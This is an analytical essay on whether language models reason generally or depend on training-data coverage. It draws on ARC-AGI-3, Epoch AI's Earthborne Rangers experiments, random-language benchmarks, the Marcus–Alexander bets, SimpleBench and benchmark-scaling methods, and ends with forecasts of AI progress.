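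Both sides can explain the jump in September. The newest models may be much better at learning new things, or their developers may have trained them on this format too. The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but not proof of AGI, and notes that the test's games have fixed rules and definite endings. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to test the same models on a different kind of game that no laboratory is likely to have targeted.

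### Learning a card game through practice

The research group Epoch AI has run something close to that test with Earthborne Rangers, a board game played almost entirely with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Few people write about the game, and an experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch uses.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives the July results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played the same part of the game 10 or 30 times. The models were given the rules, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives.

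Players lose cards from the deck as a penalty, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way, and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide later helped more.

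Epoch concluded that models were still limited by what they had trained on, since focused practice would probably have improved their play. That is true, but their need for such practice also gives considerable support to the missing-reasoning account, because the models already had the rules, plenty of attempts and a clear goal. An adult who played the same game ten times would normally get better.

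By December, the results had changed. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models since GPT-6 Astra have on average beaten the median human player and occasionally matched the best one. The human results come from only 13 people who finished, all from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators. Astra's first results also relied on a card that lets a player avoid much of the planning. The best human had used it too, but Epoch banned the card to keep the game a test of broader skill and now publishes a score for Astra from play without it.

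A high score could mean only that a model started out better, so Epoch also measures how much a model improves with practice. It gives the model eight practice playthroughs and then two more, takes the best score from those two, and subtracts the same model's best score in two playthroughs without practice. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained 2 or 3.

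An outside audit had argued that Epoch's setup held the models back, for example by letting their notes fill up with anecdotes, so the flat results in July may have understated what models could learn. But Epoch kept most of the setup, and the newer models still improved. Playing the game doesn't change their parameters, so they improved by writing better notes. This weakens any claim that models can't learn from experience, though a gain of 2 or 3 objectives out of 21 after eight long games is modest.

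### Randomly generated languages

An obscure game can still resemble well-known ones. Random generation offers more protection, because nobody has chosen a task that feels natural to people.

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, used tiny imaginary machines with three internal states. Such a machine reads the letters a, b and c one at a time. Each letter moves it to a state that depends only on the letter and its current state, and the new state determines whether it outputs 1 or 0. One simple pattern is to output 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even:

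a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

The model has to supply the missing last digit, 1. The real test used 30 letters, and the basic prompt didn't explain where the digits came from.

Gupta and colleagues compared models with a rule that requires no understanding. The rule takes the last three characters, finds where they appeared before, and copies whatever came next. Here the last three are "a0a", which appeared once before, followed by 1, so the rule gives the right answer.

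| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always giving the more common digit | 69% |
| GPT-5, without an explanation | 84% |
| Copying what followed the same three characters | 91% |
| Checking every possible three-state machine | 96% |
| GPT-5, told that a three-state machine produced the digits | 97% |

No method can be right every time, because the examples sometimes fit several machines. With the basic prompts, every model did worse than the copying rule. Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models can't generalize to entirely new language problems.

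The last row suggests a narrower weakness. Once GPT-5 knew what kind of pattern to look for, it still had to work out which machine had produced the digits, and it did this about as well as anyone could. It did equally well when the prompt described a house with coloured rooms and portals, so its success didn't depend on recognising a technical term. As with Sotala's sliding puzzle, the model could carry out a good method but didn't choose it by itself.

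The hint helped less in a harder version, in which models had to complete a string after seeing 30 valid ones. The description of the house raised GPT-5's accuracy from 78% to 88%, but a similar copying rule scored 90% and an exhaustive search scored 100%. The languages may also not be new to the models, since only 78,786 of this kind exist and training data could include some of them. Choosing languages at random only ensures that the test doesn't favour familiar ones.

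In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) used far larger languages, which a model is extremely unlikely to have seen. They gave the model every rule it needed and asked whether the rules could produce a certain string of words. One rule might be that an S consists of an A followed by a B, and another that a C can be the word "t43". The largest sets had almost 500 rules for combining parts, and the strings had up to 50 words.

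Most models did well with few rules and short strings, but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, with more rules and longer strings. The best model, o3, averaged 70%. In their written reasoning, the GPT-4.1 models often tried to build short strings from the rules, but as the strings got longer, they increasingly guessed, for instance from the length of the string. They also began to write less, although they had used only about a tenth of the space available. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but it got shorter in the same way, and Petty and colleagues infer that these models had also started guessing.

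Failure on the largest problems is not evidence about general reasoning, because solving them takes more steps than any model could write out. The standard method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, which is about 60 million steps for 500 rules and 50 words. A model could therefore fail these problems for lack of space, even though the missing-reasoning account also predicts failure when a model has every rule and has to combine them in an unfamiliar way.

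The drop in accuracy between 5 and 15 words is more informative, because the models gave up with most of their space unused. Even at those lengths, the standard method could take thousands of steps, which few people would finish by hand. Petty and colleagues tested their models in spring 2025 and had them answer in text. A current model that can run code would probably write a short program for the task, as Claude did for the sliding puzzle.

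### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems rule out copying better than any of these tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved several, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by lines, you can choose a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice, as long as no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network.

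Solving such a problem refutes the strictest version of Ruthenis's template account. It is also evidence against the idea that training must cover each combination of steps. A new proof puts many steps in an order that nobody has written down, so the model must have some general way of combining them, at least in mathematics.

It is harder to say whether this ability extends beyond heavily trained subjects like mathematics. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models' reasoning depends on how well their training covered a field, while human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. The claim about humans seems too strong, since nobody proves theorems about networks without first studying them. But people reason competently about errands and new games without special training, and a proof can't show whether a model would do the same.

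A model also needs to find a proof only once. A laboratory can let it try hundreds of times and discard the failures, while someone who asks about the car wash gets a single answer. Solved conjectures therefore show what a model can do at its best but reveal little about how often it makes mistakes. First Proof, in which the best model solved six of ten unseen problems, is more useful for measuring that.

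In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous conjecture but scored 7.8% on games that untrained people could finish, which suggested that its reasoning was confined to a well-trained subject. With OpenAI's settings, it then scored within ten points of the estimated human average on the public games. By September, GPT-6 Astra was playing the private games better than most people. Whatever caused these improvements, models can now do well at both advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games.

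Both kinds of test, conjectures and unexplained games, are obviously problems to work out, so a model has good reason to think hard and check its ideas. The car-wash question and the unpuzzles lack that cue, so neither a proof nor a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model will notice when the usual answer doesn't apply.

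## What scaling has done to failures on simple tasks

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2 had failed. Over the next three years, OpenAI replaced the model twice while the prompts stayed the same. The list unintentionally became the longest record of whether models have got better at simple questions, though as a natural experiment it is badly controlled.

### Fifteen prompts and three generations of GPT

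Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginning of a passage and let it write the rest. In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, Scott Alexander gave a later version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly you mark. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, from an August 2020 article by Marcus and Ernest Davis, and counted four and a half successes. In 2023, GPT-4 answered all fifteen correctly.

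Two of the prompts show how much changed:

| Prompt, in brief | Earlier answer | Later GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four plates have one cookie each. How many cookies are there? | GPT-2: "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" | "4" |
| I left my clothes at the dry cleaner's and haven't collected them. Where are they? | Original GPT-3: "I have a lot of clothes." | "Your clothes are at the dry cleaner's." |

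Some of the other failures were debatable. The later GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". That is wrong as an answer to a question about New Jersey, but it is a sensible guess at how real text would continue, because Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When Alexander asked about the first language of someone from Trenton, the model's answer was English. This is reporting bias again, and some of the early failures came from testing a text predictor as if it were a question-answering system.

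Alexander claims in his title that size solves such mistakes, but his comparison doesn't quite test the effect of size. Marcus identified the later GPT-3 as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions rather than by enlarging it.

Davis found another problem with the comparison. Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong. A model that answers each prompt correctly half the time, at random, would seem to fix about half of its failures on a retest without having improved. The newer model's score of four and a half out of six isn't far above half. When Davis went back over all the questions from the 2020 article, he found fewer wild answers and some real corrections, but the newer version also got some questions wrong that the older one had got right.

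GPT-4's result is much harder to put down to luck. A model with an even chance on each prompt would get all fifteen right about once in 33,000 tries. GPT-4 could have been trained on the prompts, though, since they had been online for up to three years. Alexander had tried to rule this out for GPT-3 by testing a similar new example alongside each original, and found no sign that OpenAI had patched those prompts. GPT-4 also answered a couple of reworded versions correctly, which is reassuring but not a proper test.

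### Marcus's reply

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that newer models had fixed some of his examples but none of the general problems behind them, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win.

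Marcus and Alexander largely agreed about what the next model would do, but disagreed about what followed from that. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, and thought GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt. Alexander imagined a test containing every reasoning problem you might ask a person. If GPT-2 got 20% right and GPT-3 got 40%, he asked why some later GPT shouldn't get 100%. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He guessed that the human brain had the equivalent of a hundred trillion, though he called this the "irresponsible" answer. He didn't see how poor reasoning in a network a thousand times smaller than the brain could show that a brain-sized one would also reason poorly.

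Marcus thought the improvement came from longer and longer word sequences in the training data, and that no amount of such data would produce a model of the world. He thought a bigger network might just make its first mistake after three paragraphs instead of one.

Marcus's claim that failures are easy to find, like Sotala's prediction, can stay true even as models improve a lot. In 2025, Marcus found half a dozen mistakes by an image generator in less than an hour. If he made one attempt a minute, the failure rate was about 10%. At a rate of 1%, he could still find six in about ten hours. The number of attempts is therefore much more informative than the number of failures. Marcus and Davis did report their attempts in earlier work, including all of the roughly 150 they made with GPT-3.

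Marcus predicted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. That deadline is a year away, but the car-wash question and similar questions suggest that he was still right in mid-2026, at least about text.

### How the bets and predictions stand

Alexander's own bet was about image generators. A reader called Vitor had said that they needed a real internal model of the world to follow complicated instructions, and that solving this would take something close to human-level AI. The two agreed on five prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, the best model got at least three exactly right, with ten tries at each.

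Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* tells how this went:

| Date | Model | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

The agreed judge confirmed that Alexander had won, and Marcus accepted the result. But people who shared Alexander's optimism had expected a win much sooner. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would win the bet during 2023, but none did.

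Marcus argued that success on five public prompts showed only that a model could handle those prompts, since developers can generate extra training data for any known problem. GPT-4o had failed four times in a row to draw his scene, which included a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander had also found that his own harder prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key, still came out slightly wrong. He compared this to a person who hears a long list once and can't hold it all in mind.

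In 2022 Alexander had also given probabilities for five broader predictions:

| Prediction | Probability | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model will be much better than 2022's best, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Models are much better. The wording still requires Marcus to agree |
| Before 2030, a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Open. Models would probably beat the ten-year-old, but embarrassing errors continue |
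| AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open, but today's leading models do |
| It also won't need symbolic systems that people deliberately add | 66% | Open, and depends on whether running code counts |
| It won't need any further paradigm shift at all | 40% | Open, and depends on whether RL for long reasoning counts |

The second prediction matters most here, and only half of it has held up. A model can do better than a child on average but still make simple mistakes, such as telling someone to leave the car at home.

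### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a better measure than a list of famous failures. Its 213 multiple-choice questions cover space, time and social situations, and include trick questions. People without specialist knowledge find most of the questions easy. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers the whole set five times, and each question has six options. Guessing would therefore score about 17%.

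The best score has more than doubled in two years:

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The human baseline is 83.7%, so models seem to have passed it in September. The evidence for the last row is weaker than for the others because it comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard on September 8, which marks the figures as unverified. In mid-November, the introduction on SimpleBench's site still named Claude Fable, at 81.9%, as the top model and put people ahead of every model tested. That introduction may just be out of date, since the benchmark's creator wrote in the newsletter Signal to Noise that new scores go up on another site first.

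The human baseline is too rough for a three-point lead to mean much. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all nine were equally good, chance could shift their average by about five points in either direction. They were also native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they may not be typical. It's safer to say that the best models now do about as well as a small group of educated adults. That is still a big change from 2024, when o1-preview got 58% of the questions wrong.

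The test's standard prompt also helps models by describing the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks "the most realistic answer". The car-wash question includes no such hint. Developers have had two years to train models on questions in the test's style, though they may not have done so.

GPT-6 Astra scores 83.6% on SimpleBench, according to Tabbit's record, which is almost exactly the human average. OpenAI reports near-perfect scores for it on FrontierMath's hardest tier and ARC-AGI-3. This seems to fit Gans's prediction that failures become rarer while the weakest areas stay weak relative to the rest. But people also missed 16% of the SimpleBench questions, and some of those may be ambiguous, so it is unclear what a perfect reasoner would score.

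### Size, data and training changed together

Either explanation can account for all of this progress. Developers usually trained larger models on more text, which was more likely to include what the simple questions require. The larger models may also have learned to reason better. Developers changed their training methods at the same time, and could patch any failure that became well known.

Some figures that Anthropic's chief science officer published in December 2026 help to pull these causes apart. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL. A lower loss means better prediction. He compared it with Anthropic's version of a general capability index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a report by a Chinese technology site, gives the numbers for several OpenAI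 models. SimpleBench's leaderboard has scores for the same four:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | SimpleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 34.5% |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 40.1% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 53.1% |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing. GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text, got about twice as many questions right, so better pretraining seems to help with simple questions. But before RL, o1 and o3 predicted text only about as well as GPT-4o, and they still beat its score by even more than GPT-4.5 did. Most of their gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

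The later training seems to have taught o1 and o3 to make better use of written reasoning. GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning, because the SimpleBench prompt for ordinary models includes an instruction to think step by step, but it still scored only 17.8%.

The three Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 had almost identical pretraining losses, but their SimpleBench scores rose from 27.5% to 41.4% to 44.9%.

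If the loss accurately reflects what a model learned from its training text, this is evidence against blaming simple failures on that text alone. But it may not, because the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, and a few thousand documents about errands would barely change it. RL also adds training material. OpenAI hasn't said what its RL exercises contain, and some could closely resemble SimpleBench questions.

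Size by itself seems to have mattered less than many people assumed. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 23.0% on SimpleBench, only three points more than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, although Meta trained the smaller model with a later recipe. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic cofounder, also credited algorithms with much of the recent improvement but said computing power remains an important basis for research.

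So calling the whole record a result of scaling is misleading, and so is assuming that "algorithmic progress" means better reasoning. The term covers almost anything that gets more ability out of the same computation. One example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is from 2022. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of training text, and they corrected this by training smaller models on more text. That counts as an algorithmic improvement, but it also increases what the training data covers.

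An algorithm that lets a model learn a new skill from fewer examples would fix what Sutskever thinks is wrong with current models. Kaplan doesn't say in the statement how much of the progress came from such algorithms.

### One scale for many benchmarks

If models were developing a general ability, their scores on different benchmarks should rise together. If developers were only filling separate gaps, the scores might rise at different times, depending on what each laboratory worked on. This is hard to check directly because early models score near zero on a benchmark and later ones score near 100%, so no benchmark stays useful for long, and because few models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks.

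Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got around this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In its basic form, each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which says how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

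1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

Take two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, one with difficulty 130 and one with difficulty 150:

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
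| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

A model that took only the harder test and scored 27% would get a capability of 140, as would one that took only the easier test and scored 73%. The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as some models have taken both tests.

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year up to early 2025, while the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 by June 2026. Epoch AI points out that the acceleration roughly coincides with the growing use of RL. This fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3.

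One number can summarise a model's benchmark results reasonably well, which suggests that something general is improving. About 40 models appear both in Epoch's data and on SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard, and their scores on the two have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Epoch also collects SimpleBench results, so this figure is slightly too high if Epoch's index includes them. Models that do well on a mixture of mostly difficult benchmarks therefore tend to do well on simple questions too.

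The exceptions are large, though:

| Model | Epoch's index | SimpleBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 140.7 | 22.1% |
| o3-mini | 141.5 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 58.8% |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 38.7% |

o3-mini scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index but got only about half as many simple questions right. Among models that scored between 140 and 147 on the index, SimpleBench scores ranged from 22% to 62%. A model's index score is enough to guess whether it came from 2024 or late 2025, but not whether it was good at everyday reasoning compared with other models of its time.

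The SimpleBench paper suggests that OpenAI may have optimised GPT-4o for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning. The same could explain o3-mini's performance. This explanation would fit the coverage account, but it also fits the view that these models lack general reasoning, because their strength in mathematics evidently didn't carry over to simple questions.

The newest models still improve unevenly. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the commentator Zvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was very intelligent but had regressed in many kinds of usefulness. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement.

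Even a perfect fit to a single scale wouldn't prove that models have a general ability. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and concluded that they differed in general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied that you would see the same pattern if each test drew on many separate abilities and different tests shared some of them.

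Thomson's reply also applies to language models. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, and each model's training covers each skill well or badly, independently of the others. Two benchmarks each draw on 400 of the skills, chosen at random, so on average they share 160. Scores on the two benchmarks will have a correlation of about 160/400, or 0.4, across models, even though the models have no general ability.

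Progress over time strengthens the correlation. Laboratories add data on mathematics, law, cooking and customer service in the same years, so later models will be better at all of them even if learning one never helps with another. The index can't distinguish this from a general ability, because Ho and colleagues designed it to describe how capable models are, not why. Finding a general ability requires transfer experiments, such as the mathematics training by Huan, Neubig and colleagues.

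### "Never" and "not yet"

Vitor and Marcus both claimed in 2022 that this kind of system wouldn't manage such tasks without a fundamentally new design. Vitor's prediction failed on the prompts he had agreed to. Marcus wrote that large language models were inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world unless developers combined them with symbolic systems. His fifteen prompts and most of SimpleBench test this understanding, and models now do well on both by answering in text. As far as developers have disclosed, the underlying networks still descend from GPT-3. At most, the 2022 claim now seems to apply to the last few percent of these tasks.

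In a later exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main point in 2022 had been that scaling up training data alone wouldn't solve hallucinations and reasoning. This narrower claim still stands, and the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o1 gives it some support, since RL improved performance on simple questions more than better pretraining did. But better pretraining doubled the score, and laboratories then stopped relying on it alone, so nobody found out how much further the score would have risen. The claim also has little bearing on today's models, which get a large part of their ability from RL.

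"Not yet" is much easier to defend. On this view, models have a general ability to reason, but it is weaker and less dependable than a person's, and it improves with each generation. Alexander suggested this about GPT-3, and it fits both the steady rise on SimpleBench and the failures people keep finding. It would count against this view if scores on new simple questions stopped rising while scores on difficult benchmarks kept going up. So far there is no sign of that, although gains shrink near the top of any test.

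The version of the coverage account in which a model's ability on simple tasks depends mainly on its pretraining text now looks wrong, because GPT-4o and o3 differ so much on these tasks despite having almost the same pretraining loss. It also seems less plausible now that developers have to find and fill every gap separately. SimpleBench covers many kinds of situation, and it would be odd if several competing laboratories had all happened to patch most of them within two years.

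The missing coverage may still have come later, from RL exercises that nobody outside the labs has seen. OpenAI or Anthropic could test this by training two copies of a model, one with everyday scenarios in its RL and one without, and comparing them on simple questions. If the copy without them did just as well, its practice on mathematics and code must have taught it something that also works on everyday tasks.

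## What each explanation implies for forecasts of AI progress

Until a laboratory publishes an experiment like that, forecasters have to guess how far progress in one area will spread. Suppose a model fails 40% of simple questions in each of 100 everyday areas, and two years later its average failure rate is 20%. The developer may have trained it on 50 of the areas and eliminated failures in only those 50. Or the model may have become better at reasoning and now fail half as often in all 100. The expected failure rate in a 101st area is 40% in the first case and 20% in the second.

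### Three forecasts

If gaps in training data are the main limit and developers can produce the missing data, the gaps will close one by one, fastest where a program can check answers and slowest where every example takes an experiment or an expert's judgement. This forecast would look wrong if, by the end of 2028, models had improved as quickly on secret questions about subjects no developer had reason to target as on code.

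If models lack general reasoning and current training can't supply it, they will keep improving in the areas they train on, but progress in other areas will require a new method. Past trends can't predict when someone will discover that method. It could be soon. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that laboratories are content to scale for now, but would all start searching for a new approach if scaling stalled. Progress might then be slow for years and suddenly become very fast. Evidence against this forecast would be models built with today's methods learning several unfamiliar kinds of game or job about as quickly as people do. The gains from practice in Earthborne Rangers are limited evidence of such learning.

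If general reasoning grows with scale, many gaps will close at the same time, including ones that nobody has noticed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects something like this. In early 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his hypothesis about scaling hadn't changed since 2017. He gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, according to Zvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Patel objected that models can't be very general if they need checkable tasks to learn from. Amodei replied that they already generalize a good deal beyond such tasks. However, he also lists the quality and distribution of data among the things that matter for scaling, so his forecast doesn't depend on reasoning alone. It would count against his forecast if two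 more generations of models got better at mathematics and code but no better at new everyday questions.

### Weak reasoning that makes models hungry for data

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong combines the two explanations. It uses psychologists' distinction between crystallized intelligence (knowledge and skill built up from experience) and fluid intelligence (the ability to handle new problems). Its author thinks that language models have a lot of crystallized intelligence but little fluid intelligence compared with people who are equally good at the trained tasks. The two kinds are ends of a scale that runs from pure pattern matching to the ability to size up any situation and invent the tools it calls for.

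If models are weak at the fluid end, progress in each field depends on data from that field. The essay considers a world in which laboratories are close to using up human-written text, which Epoch AI expects to happen between 2026 and 2032. They then need artificial data or new data from each field, and models don't generalize well enough to make up for what is missing. The expected progress differs a lot by field:

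| Field | Expected progress | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code, mathematics and digital games | Fastest | Programs can generate and check the practice |
| Business operations | Strong once companies deploy AI widely | Ordinary use produces data |
| Operating robots | Strong once developers can supply the data | Basic physics is easy to simulate, but homes vary in layout, lighting and materials |
| Protein structure, genomics and finance | Possibly strong at first | A lot of data exists, but training could use it up |
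| Medicine and biology in living bodies | Held back until experiments expand | So many things interact that simulation is hard, and experiments are expensive |

AI research falls between the tasks that are easy to train models for and those that are hard. Laboratories train models for it directly, and much of it is code, but long projects provide few training examples, and real research is more open-ended than a test. The essay describes AI making research ten times as fast as conceivable, but only after years of gruelling effort.

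The author puts only about 20% on worlds where this hunger for data seriously slows progress, compared with the median forecast of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. Advanced models might write much better simulations, or work out a field's principles from the data that already exists. The essay also lists evidence against its own hypothesis:

- Models are improving in many areas at once.
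- They have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their basic training probably hasn't changed much.
- They do better when they reason for longer, which a collection of simple rules of thumb wouldn't allow.
- They play the negotiation game Diplomacy well without special training, and they solve ARC puzzles.

Some of this evidence is weak. The ARC result shows little, since Gemini used the test's colour code without being given it. The chess argument depends on a guess about training data, and Karpathy made the opposite guess about an earlier jump in chess ability. The benefit of longer reasoning is better evidence, and the autumn results on games whose rules weren't explained, which came after the essay, add to it. The hypothesis would be hard to defend if, by the end of 2028, a model could predict the results of new animal experiments as well as specialists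 can, even though its developer had collected little new biological data.

### Two people who became less sceptical

In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Egg Syntax argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that forecasts of AGI within a few years depend on whether models can reason carefully in novel situations. If they can't, and neither scale nor added software fixes it, AGI is at least one breakthrough away. The strongest evidence that models couldn't reason this way was that they did badly at rearranging coloured blocks, scheduling meetings and solving ARC puzzles. When researchers disguised the block problems with odd words or random strings, even the largest models got almost none right. Egg Syntax noted that this test was harsh, because the most heavily disguised versions would have baffled people too. Egg Syntax gave a 65% chance, "with high uncertainty", that the current approach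 would lead to models doing original AI research.

Four months later, o1-preview did far better at the block problems, including the disguised ones. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) therefore gave a shorter estimate of the time to AGI. Egg Syntax also ran experiments in which models had to work out the laws of invented scientific domains. They could do this up to some level of complexity, though not reliably. By the time of *General Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the introduction to the series, Egg Syntax considered the question answered. It gave an 85% chance that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they would reach AGI, meaning they could do most cognitive tasks as well as most people.

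Those two figures assume that progress doesn't run into a shortage of data or computing power. If models turned out to need so much data that it ran short, the assumption would fail and the forecast would go untested. The 80% also has no date, so nothing that happens by 2028 can refute it. But we can test Egg Syntax's main reason, which is that the next generation of models usually has whatever ability sceptics single out as missing. Developers have known about the car wash problem since February 2026. If two more generations still told people to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, that would break the pattern.

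Sotala changed his mind because of an argument rather than a test. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, he was 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change his overall picture, because a longer chain of reasoning doesn't help if it goes in the wrong direction. A reader replied that training on long reasoning might give models the feedback they lacked. Sotala first answered that he had noticed no clear improvement in Claude's fiction with extended thinking. He then considered the question from the opposite angle, and realised that doing so was itself a general habit that a developer could teach a model.

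A model could regularly check its writing for anything unrealistic or inconsistent with what came earlier. Since Claude often recognised a mistake once Sotala pointed it out, these checks might catch most of the mistakes in his stories. Developers could then train the model on the corrected versions so that it avoided such mistakes in its first draft. Sotala cut his confidence to "30% at most".

The weak point of Sotala's revised view is that a model can check its work and still miss the error, as Claude did with the sliding puzzle. But o1 and o3's large gains on simple questions fit the revised view better than his original one. If models that reread their own stories still lost track of a jacket in 2028 as often as they do now, that would count against the revised view.

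### Patel and the results in mathematics

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Advances in mathematics were an important reason, and he also cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. By that measure, Egg Syntax's 85% forecast has already come true.

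Forecasters have misjudged what success in mathematics would imply about AI before. Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark. Three years later, in *Grant Sanderson* (June 2026), Patel acknowledged that Sanderson had been right.

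Patel's new argument depends on AI research resembling the part of mathematics that models are good at, not on skill at mathematics spreading to everything else. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence of models asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answered that they had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He argued that mathematicians value a conjecture mainly for the ideas it leads to, whereas a laboratory will accept any recipe that improves training, even if no one understands why.

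In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that today's models are narrow. GPT-6 can solve a famous problem, he said, but "it can't be my video editor". He expects narrow skill at AI research to produce the more general systems that come next. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project similarly thinks that weaknesses such as needing too much data will disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. If they are right, AGI could arrive soon even if today's models lack general reasoning, because the models would help find the missing method.

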